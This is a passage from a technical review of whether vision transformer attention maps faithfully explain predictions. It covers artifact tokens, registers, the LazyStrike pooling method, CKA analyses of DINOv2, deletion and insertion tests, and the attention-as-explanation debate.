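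Like LOST, Point-in-Box depends on a single patch, so a few artifacts could lower it drastically. If artifact tokens usually had the highest patch scores, removing them should have raised Point-in-Box. It did not, so many other background patches must also resemble the class token.

Registers might even help produce this resemblance. Suppose every patch receives the same vector of length 1 from a register, and this vector points in the class token's direction. A sky patch adds local content of length 0.5, orthogonal to that vector, and an object patch adds orthogonal content of length 2. The sky patch then has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the class token, and the object patch only 0.45. The sky patch scores higher because it has less local content, which can happen without any high-norm tokens. Shi and colleagues do not test this mechanism, but it would be consistent with the broadcast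 sinks that Fesser and colleagues found.

### Masking the highest-scoring patches

Shi and colleagues also tested whether a label-trained ViT-B/16 needs the pixels under its highest-scoring patches. They masked patches in the input image, starting with the highest scores, and ran the model again. Accuracy did not fall when they masked up to 70% of the image, and at some masking levels it rose by about one point. When they started with the lowest scores, masking 70% of the image reduced accuracy by up to 60 points.

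A map of patch scores would therefore be nearly the reverse of a useful explanation for this model, because it would mostly highlight areas whose pixels the model doesn't need and leave the object dark.

The experiment says less about the tokens, because the network can still store and pass on information at the masked positions.

### The lazy aggregation hypothesis

Shi and colleagues attribute these results to what they call lazy aggregation. An image-level label does not specify where the object is, and attention lets every patch receive information from every other patch. They propose that the model therefore learns a shortcut in which information about the object spreads into the many background tokens, and the class token collects it from there.

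Separate experiments tested the two parts of the hypothesis. One reduced the number of background tokens by training a Base transformer with patches of 28 by 28 pixels instead of 16 by 16. This lowered their share by about 10%. Point-in-Box rose from 44% to 52%, but classification accuracy fell from 62% to 55%.

One experiment restricted attention to small windows in a Small transformer to limit the spread of information. With windows in four layers, Point-in-Box rose from 50.1% to 52.1% and accuracy fell from 72.3% to 71.7%. With windows in every layer, Point-in-Box reached 59.8% and accuracy fell to 63.9%.

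The window experiment is good evidence that long-range attention helps make background patches resemble the class token. The patch-size experiment is harder to interpret because larger patches also give the model fewer tokens and a coarser view of the image. Neither experiment shows that the class token gets its information from the background tokens. The class token could get this information directly from the object, while the background tokens collect the same information separately.

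### Building the class vector from selected patches

The remedy, LazyStrike, drops the class token at the end of the network and instead averages selected patch tokens to form the vector that represents the whole image.

The selection treats the entries of each patch token as a signal. LazyStrike smooths this signal by applying a Fourier transform, weakening the high frequencies and transforming it back. If x is an entry of the token and x̂ is its smoothed value, the stability score is

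$$s = \frac{\hat{x}}{|\hat{x} - x| + \varepsilon}$$

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. An entry of 2 that smoothing changes to 1.9 scores about 19, and an entry of 2 that changes to 0.5 scores about 0.3. For each entry of the image vector, the method averages that entry over the K patches with the highest scores.

The researchers argue that object patches vary less from entry to entry than background patches do. This criterion is surprising because the order of a token's entries normally has no meaning. But training with the criterion could give the order a meaning, since the network can adapt to it.

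Point-in-Box scores rose from 42.7% to 55.1% for the label-trained model, from 39.8% to 50.1% for CLIP, and from 44.5% to 69.7% for DINO (another comparison gives DINO's starting score as 45.3%). The high norms also disappeared. On PASCAL VOC 2012, the IoU of masks made from a label-trained Small transformer's patch scores rose from 29.5 to 41.9, compared with 47.7 for an ordinary DINO model. On VOC 2007, boxes drawn from a DINO-trained model's patch scores reached a CorLoc of 64.4, higher than the 61.9 LOST reached with the original DINO.

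Most of the improvement seems to come from selecting patches at all. Shi and colleagues compared several ways of forming the image vector in a caption-trained model, measuring how well the patch features labelled regions of PASCAL VOC photographs. Averaging all 196 patches gave a score of 13.5, and averaging the 98 most stable ones gave 75.9. But taking the largest value of each entry across patches, with no Fourier transform, gave 71.9. The stability rule had a clearer advantage in classification accuracy, at 56.2% compared with 53.1%.

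For a label-trained model with 49 patches, selecting seven for each entry raised CorLoc on VOC 2007 from 15.8 to 32.1, while classification accuracy stayed almost the same (64.8% compared with 64.9%). A model can therefore classify about equally well whether its patch features locate objects well or badly.

### What Point-in-Box implies for attention maps

The original DINO has clean attention maps but a low Point-in-Box score, so a low score does not imply a bad attention map. The class token can closely resemble a background patch it barely attends to, because both contain the same image-wide information.

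LazyStrike's success does not show that it repairs attention maps. Its image vector no longer comes from a class token, so there is no final class-token attention map to compare. Shi and colleagues instead count how many entries of the image vector each patch helped to form. In their examples, the patches with the highest counts were on the object. These counts describe how the model averages its final patch tokens, but those tokens have already exchanged information in earlier layers.

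Patch scores matter more for maps that compare CLIP's patch tokens with a text prompt. CLIP's training brings the image vector close to the matching caption's vector, so background patches that resemble the image vector will tend to match the caption too. Registers are unlikely to fix such a map if they leave this resemblance in place.

To test attention itself, researchers could record how often the patch with the most class-token attention falls inside the object's box. If that patch were a background artifact, the map would fail the test even if the rest of it followed the object, so registers should raise the score sharply in models with strong artifacts.

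## Whether a clean attention map shows what the model used

In a model with registers, the class token can get most of its information from the registers, which the attention map leaves out. The map can therefore be free of artifacts and follow the object closely while showing only a small part of the information the class token received.

### The patch integration assumption

Under the patch integration assumption, the class token's output is an average of local patch features weighted by the attention map. Lappe and Giese, who named the assumption, note that researchers use it to trace a model's overall behaviour to regions of the image. The assumption holds only if the output comes from the patch tokens and each patch token describes its own patch.

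Artifact tokens break the link between a token and its patch, because a token on a patch of sky may hold information about an aircraft. Registers largely restore that link, but they also give the class token a source of information outside the patches. Leaving aside the class token's attention to itself, the output of the last attention layer is now the sum of a patch part and a register part:

$$o = \underbrace{\sum_{i \in \text{patches}} a_i v_i}_{\text{patch part}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j \in \text{registers}} a_j v_j}_{\text{register part}}$$

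The map shows only the weights in the patch part, and the usual scaling hides how large they are. As an invented example, take 196 patches, of which 40 show the object, and let each object patch have 2.7 times the weight of a background patch. If the patches together hold 90% of the attention, an object patch has a weight of 0.92% and a background patch 0.34%. If they hold only 10%, the weights are 0.10% and 0.04%. Let p be the share of attention that all the patches hold together, and wᵢ one patch's share of that amount. The patch's brightness is then

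$$b_i = \frac{p\,w_i - p\,w_{\min}}{p\,w_{\max} - p\,w_{\min}} = \frac{w_i - w_{\min}}{w_{\max} - w_{\min}}$$

The total share p cancels out, so both maps show the same white object on a black background. Masks made from the two maps would also be identical and have the same localisation score.

### Patches and registers in four sizes of DINOv2

Lappe and Giese measured attention to patches and to registers in the four published DINOv2 models with registers: small (21 million parameters), base (86 million), large (300 million) and giant (1.1 billion). They ran the models on the COCO validation images, averaged the class token's last-layer attention over the heads, and added it up separately for each token type.

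The small and base models attended mainly to the patches, while the large and giant models attended more to the registers. In the giant model, the share of the class token's attention that went to the patches varied between images, from most of it to almost none.

Registers may receive a large share of attention and still contribute little to the output, because their value vectors could be short or repeat what the patches supply. Lappe and Giese therefore recomputed the output of the last attention layer twice for every image, once with the attention to all registers set to zero and once with the attention to all patches set to zero. They compared each result with the full output using centred kernel alignment (CKA).

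CKA measures whether two sets of vectors arrange the same images in the same way. Let X be a matrix with one row per image, holding the full outputs, and let Y hold the outputs from patches alone. After subtracting the average row from each matrix,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(XX^\top XX^\top)\,\mathrm{tr}(YY^\top YY^\top)}}$$

The matrix XXᵀ has an entry for every pair of images, which is large when the two images have similar vectors. CKA is the cosine similarity between two such matrices, one for each set of vectors. It is 1 if the two sets differ only by a rotation and an overall change of scale, and 0 if the matrices have nothing in common.

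For the small and base models, the outputs from patches alone matched the full outputs almost perfectly. The match got worse as the models got larger, and in the giant model the registers alone came closer to the full outputs than the patches alone did. The pattern was the same for ImageNet images.

A classification test supported the same conclusion. Lappe and Giese randomly picked one training image and one test image for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They trained a classifier on the full outputs for the training images, then tested it on the patch-only or register-only outputs for the test images. They counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the classifier's top five guesses. The classifier did poorly on patch-only outputs from the large and giant models.

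The assumption therefore holds best in the small and base models, which had no clear outliers and needed registers least. In the giant model, the cleaned map describes the patches' contribution, which no longer represents the output. All of this evidence comes from one model family. DeiT-III Small and OpenCLIP Base have high-norm tokens even though they are fairly small, so size may not predict where the assumption fails in other families.

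### What a low match does and does not show

CKA gives the most weight to whatever varies most between images, but a particular prediction may not depend on that. The four photographs below and their vectors are invented.

| Photograph | Patch part | Register part | Full output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat indoors | (1, 0) | (0, 3) | (1, 3) |
| Cat outdoors | (1, 0) | (0, −3) | (1, −3) |
| Dog indoors | (−1, 0) | (0, 3) | (−1, 3) |
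| Dog outdoors | (−1, 0) | (0, −3) | (−1, −3) |

The CKA with the full output is 0.11 for the patch part and 0.99 for the register part. Yet a classifier that separates cats from dogs would depend entirely on the patch part. An attention map that is bright on the cat in one of these photographs would be a reasonable explanation of the answer "cat", despite the patch part's low CKA.

The one-shot test makes this less likely for ImageNet classes, because the patch part alone gave poor accuracy in the larger models. But Lappe and Giese trained the classifier on full outputs. If the registers added the same large vector to every image, removing that vector could push all the patch-only outputs to the wrong side of the classifier's boundaries, even if the outputs still separated the classes. CKA does not have this weakness, because it subtracts the average first. Training a new classifier on the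 patch part would show whether that part contains the class information. Without that test, the conclusion that the class token extracts no class-relevant information from the patches is too strong.

Lappe and Giese also give an example of a single image. The giant model with registers had a visibly cleaner map for it than the original giant model, but the patch part had a cosine similarity of −0.0092 with the layer's full output. The two vectors were almost exactly perpendicular. If the full output O is the plain sum of a patch part P and a register part R, this gives

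$$\|R\|^2 \approx \|O\|^2 + \|P\|^2$$

So the register part was longer than the patch part, and its component along the patch part's direction cancelled the patch part. The similarity does not show how short the patch part was. Lappe and Giese point out that not all images show a mismatch this extreme.

### The residual connection

Registers are not the only way around the patches. The residual connection adds the class token's existing vector to the output of attention. In a model without registers, the class token after the last attention step is

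$$o = \sum_{i \in \text{patches}} a_i v_i + a_{\text{cls}}\, v_{\text{cls}} + o_{\text{prev}}$$

where o_prev is the class token's vector from the previous layer. The class token collects information at every layer, so o_prev may already contain most of the answer. Lappe and Giese describe it as a kind of register that every standard vision transformer has.

They tested this on the original DINOv2 models, which have no registers. The residual connection has no attention weight, so they compared the lengths of o_prev and the patch contribution. Both mattered in the three smaller models, but o_prev dominated in the giant model. They also compared the class token after each layer with its final state. In the smaller models, the class token changed sharply at the last layer, but in the giant model it approached its final state gradually and the last layer made only small corrections.

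A few very large entries can distort vector lengths and cosine similarities, so centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a better check. CKA supported the same conclusion. In the larger models, the patch contribution did not match the full output, even though those patches include the artifact tokens.

Lappe and Giese suggest that the largest models have more capacity than their training task requires, so they do most of the computation before the last layer and then read the result from a few tokens. Artifact patches, registers and the class token's own vector could all hold this result. This hypothesis would explain why removing the artifacts does not restore the patch integration assumption.

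Lappe and Giese propose building models without registers and without a class token in the hidden layers, so that the final summary must come from the patches. Such a model might resume storing image-wide information in patch tokens. To prevent this, they favour training penalties on the patch tokens themselves, such as the *SINDER* method's requirement that neighbouring patches have similar tokens. Nobody has yet shown how much accuracy the full design would lose. They cite earlier work that links very simple last-layer representations to better performance, and they call for a comparison between models of matched complexity.

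### Contributions from earlier layers

These experiments concern only the last layer. A register, like the class token, starts as the same vector for every image, so anything it holds about a particular image came from the patches through attention in earlier layers. A small contribution from the patches in the last layer therefore does not mean the model did not use them.

Suppose two models recognise an aircraft on a runway. In both, the last-layer attention map is bright on the aircraft, but the patches hold only 10% of the attention and the registers hold the rest. The registers collected their information from the aircraft in one model and from the runway in the other. The map highlights the right place in the first model, even though most of the information came through the registers, but it is misleading in the second. A reader can't tell the two cases apart from the map.

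The registers may also supply information that the patches do not. Drexlin and colleagues trained linear models to predict a photograph's average colour from DINOv2's output tokens. Predictions from the average patch token explained 73.5% of the variation in colour between photographs, and adding four registers raised this to 82.0%. If the class token uses colour information from the registers, a map over the patches cannot show it.

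An unrepresentative map can still be correct about the patch part. It shows which patches the last layer drew on, although each patch's contribution also depends on the length and direction of its value vector. This would be useful to someone studying how the last layer corrects an almost finished summary, but the map is misleading as an account of the whole decision.

### Deletion and insertion tests

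A test that changes the image and runs the whole network again takes every layer into account. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed two such tests in *RISE*. The deletion test, which the wafer audit used, removes pixels in order, starting with those the map ranks highest. If the map is faithful, the probability of the predicted class should fall quickly. The insertion test starts with an empty or heavily blurred image and adds pixels in the same order, so a faithful map should make the probability rise quickly.

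The score for both tests is the area under the probability curve. Suppose a model gives "aircraft" a probability of 0.90 for the intact photograph. With one map, removing the pixels a quarter at a time lowers the probability to 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 and 0. With another, the probability falls to 0.85, 0.70, 0.30 and 0. Joining the points with straight lines gives deletion scores of about 0.23 and 0.58, so the first map does better.

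Petsiuk and colleagues designed these tests because localisation is only a proxy for what caused a decision. If a network recognises a car partly from the road, a faithful map should highlight the road, but a localisation score would count this as an error.

The results depend on what replaces the missing pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a replacement can add false evidence. For example, the network might mistake an oval piece of a photograph on a plain grey canvas for a balloon. They therefore used a blurred canvas for insertion. They used a constant value for deletion because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

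*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) tested over 15 explanation methods on a convolutional network with several kinds of replacement. The methods' ranking by deletion score changed substantially with the replacement, and the same happened on a vision transformer. In the wafer audit by Jia and colleagues, switching from zeros to blur also changed which combination of model and method scored best.

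Picard and colleagues prove that the way pixels are perturbed can change which ones look most important, even in a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of the pixels. Setting pixel i to zero removes wᵢxᵢ, its weight times its value, from the output. Adding random noise to the pixel changes the output in proportion to wᵢ, regardless of the pixel's value. Suppose a dark pixel has a weight of 2 and a value of 0.1, and a bright pixel has a weight of 1 and a value of 0.9. Zeroing the dark pixel changes the output by 0.2 and zeroing the bright one changes it by 0.9, so the bright pixel looks more important. If the same noise is added to each instead, the dark pixel looks more important because it changes the output twice as much.

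Insertion rankings were more stable, but Picard and colleagues found that 80% of the insertion score came from images very unlike the network's training images. No existing replacement they tried both removed information well and kept the images realistic. For most replacements, the network still confidently predicted some class when the replacement filled the entire image.

Vision transformers offer an alternative because they can run with some of their input tokens missing. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) compared blacking out patches in a convolutional network with dropping the corresponding tokens from a small vision transformer. When they blacked out parts of a flatworm photograph, the convolutional network classified it as a crossword puzzle, jigsaw puzzle or cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were blacked out. When they dropped the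 tokens instead, the vision transformer kept its original label or gave a reasonable one for what remained.

How well Jain and colleagues could tell good explanations from bad ones also depended on the model and how they removed image regions. They removed the regions that an explanation ranked highest and counted how often the prediction changed. In the convolutional network, random explanations did about as well as the network's own, but in the vision transformer with dropped tokens, the model's own explanations did clearly better than random ones.

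### Blank patches as places for artifacts

Painting over patches in a deletion test may also create new artifacts in models that are prone to them. Darcet and colleagues found that high-norm tokens tend to form on patches that closely resemble their neighbours, and patches within a blank block all look the same. This risk is inferred from how artifacts usually behave. Nobody seems to have measured the norms of tokens on blanked patches during such a test.

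The nearest published argument comes from *LibraGrad* (2024), a paper on gradient-based explanations. It notes that a model may use some patches as a scratchpad for its internal calculations, and can still do so after they are painted black. The paper recommends removing those patches' tokens instead and keeping the position information of the remaining tokens.

If the inference is right, painting over a sky patch that has an artifact token could remove the sky but leave the artifact. An unchanged prediction would then be good evidence that the model did not need the sky's pixels, but no evidence about whether it needed the token. The masking experiment by Shi and colleagues has the same limit. Painting over the object could also change the prediction both by removing the object and by giving the model new blank patches in which to store information.

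Dropping tokens prevents the blank patches, but it also removes places where artifacts could form. When Lu and colleagues masked an attention sink in the middle layers of CLIP Large, another token became a sink in its place. So dropping a few background tokens is probably harmless, but once most of the background is gone, artifacts may have to form on patches that show the object.

Models with registers should be easier to test, because the registers remain available no matter which patches the researcher paints over or drops. The giant DINOv2 with registers would be a good candidate, since the share of attention its registers receive varies widely between images. If the attention to registers makes the map unfaithful, deletion scores should be worst for the images whose registers receive the most attention. If the scores are the same for all images, the registers probably got their information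 from the same patches that the map highlights.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Language model researchers had already argued about whether attention weights explain predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested models that classify texts or answer questions about them. In these models, a recurrent network reads the words in order, updating a running memory as it goes, and attention then combines the results.

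Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention explained the predictions, words with high weights should also matter according to other measures, and moving the attention elsewhere should change the prediction. Neither was consistently true. For one negative film review, the model attended strongly to "waste", but they found another set of weights that emphasised "was" instead and gave essentially the same prediction. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the predicted probability by a median of only 0.006.

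Jain and Wallace's comparison of two kinds of network is the most relevant to vision transformers. On IMDb film reviews, the average rank correlation between attention weights and gradients was about 0.37 with a recurrent network and about 0.65 with a simpler network that processed each word separately before attention. They suggest that the recurrent network mixes information from other words into each word's vector, so the weight on a vector can't be read as the weight on its word. Patch tokens mix in information from other patches in much the same way, and artifact tokens are an extreme case.

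Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace's alternative weights did not come from a trained model. Jain and Wallace had chosen them separately for each text, with the rest of the network fixed, which makes it easy to find weights that leave the prediction unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention may provide "an explanation; not the explanation", so finding another explanation does not make it false.

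"Attention is not not Explanation" tested whether attention weights carry useful information by transferring them to a simple classifier that processes each word separately. On IMDb reviews, this classifier had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms) of 0.863 with equal weights for all words. The score rose to 0.905 with the attention weights of the trained recurrent model, and fell to 0.700 with weights from a model trained to make similar predictions from very different attention. The ordinary weights therefore contained information about which words matter.

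Their objection to artificial weights does not apply to Lappe and Giese, who kept the trained weights and split the model's sum into two parts. The defence that attention is one explanation among several also does not justify a map when the patches' part of that sum is small, because the defence concerns different ways of weighting the same words, and a map over patches leaves out the registers.

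Wiegreffe and Pinter also proposed a simple test that would be useful for vision transformers. They compared models trained with equal attention to every word with models that learned their attention weights. On a task of separating hockey posts from baseball posts, the F1 score was 0.934 with equal weights and 0.942 with learned ones, so the attention pattern hardly mattered. They excluded such tasks from the debate, arguing that attention cannot explain a prediction that does not depend on it.

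A researcher could keep the registers' total share of a vision transformer's last-layer attention fixed and spread the rest evenly over the patches. If the predictions stayed the same, the pattern on the map would have had little effect on them at that layer. If they changed, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model was not trained with even weights. Lappe and Giese's results suggest that the predictions would change little in the giant model, at least for images where it relies mainly on registers.

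Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the answer depends on whether the reader wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. A clean map that follows the object is plausible and may contain real information about the patches, as the attention weights did about the words. But neither property shows that the patches determined the output.

### What ViT-5's cleaner maps prove

*ViT-5*, the updated vision transformer with four registers, shows how easily a clean attention map can be taken as evidence of spatial understanding. The paper compares its Large model's attention maps with those of DeiT-III Large. The ViT-5 maps are clearer and follow the objects better, which the paper describes as "improved spatial understanding". It credits the combination of registers and rotary position embeddings, which rotate the queries and keys so that attention depends on the relative positions of two patches.

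The maps show that the class token's attention to the patches is less concentrated on the background. But registers would produce this change by taking over the artifacts' role, even if the model represented spatial structure no better. The maps also omit the class token's attention to the registers, so it could get most of its information from them without the maps showing it.

The paper's own measurements allow a more direct check. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet, in percent, for three versions of the model.

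| Version | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| No registers | 82.04 | 84.02 | 84.61 |
| Registers without rotary embeddings | 81.95 | 83.90 | 84.37 |
| Registers with rotary embeddings | 82.16 | 84.16 | 84.86 |

Registers without rotary embeddings made the models slightly less accurate than having no registers. If they cleaned the attention maps, as the original registers did for Darcet and colleagues, the cleaner maps came with lower accuracy. Even the best version of registers raised accuracy by at most 0.25 percentage points. Differences this small could come partly from chance variation between training runs, and ImageNet accuracy is only a weak test of spatial understanding.

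Segmentation provides better evidence, because the model has to label every part of a scene. On ADE20k, ViT-5 outscored DeiT-III by 52.0 to 49.3 at the Large size, 49.1 to 48.0 at Base, and 47.5 to 45.2 at Small. These results support the claim that ViT-5 represents spatial detail better, independently of any attention maps. They do not show how much of the improvement comes from registers, because the two designs differ in several other ways.

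They also do not show that the class token uses the better patch tokens. A segmentation model reads the patch tokens directly, whereas the class token may draw mainly on registers or on its own earlier state. ViT-5 Large has 304 million parameters, about as many as the DINOv2 Large in which Lappe and Giese found that the patch part did not match the full output. ViT-5 learned from labels and has a different design, so it may not show the same mismatch, but repeating their comparison on it would require no new training.
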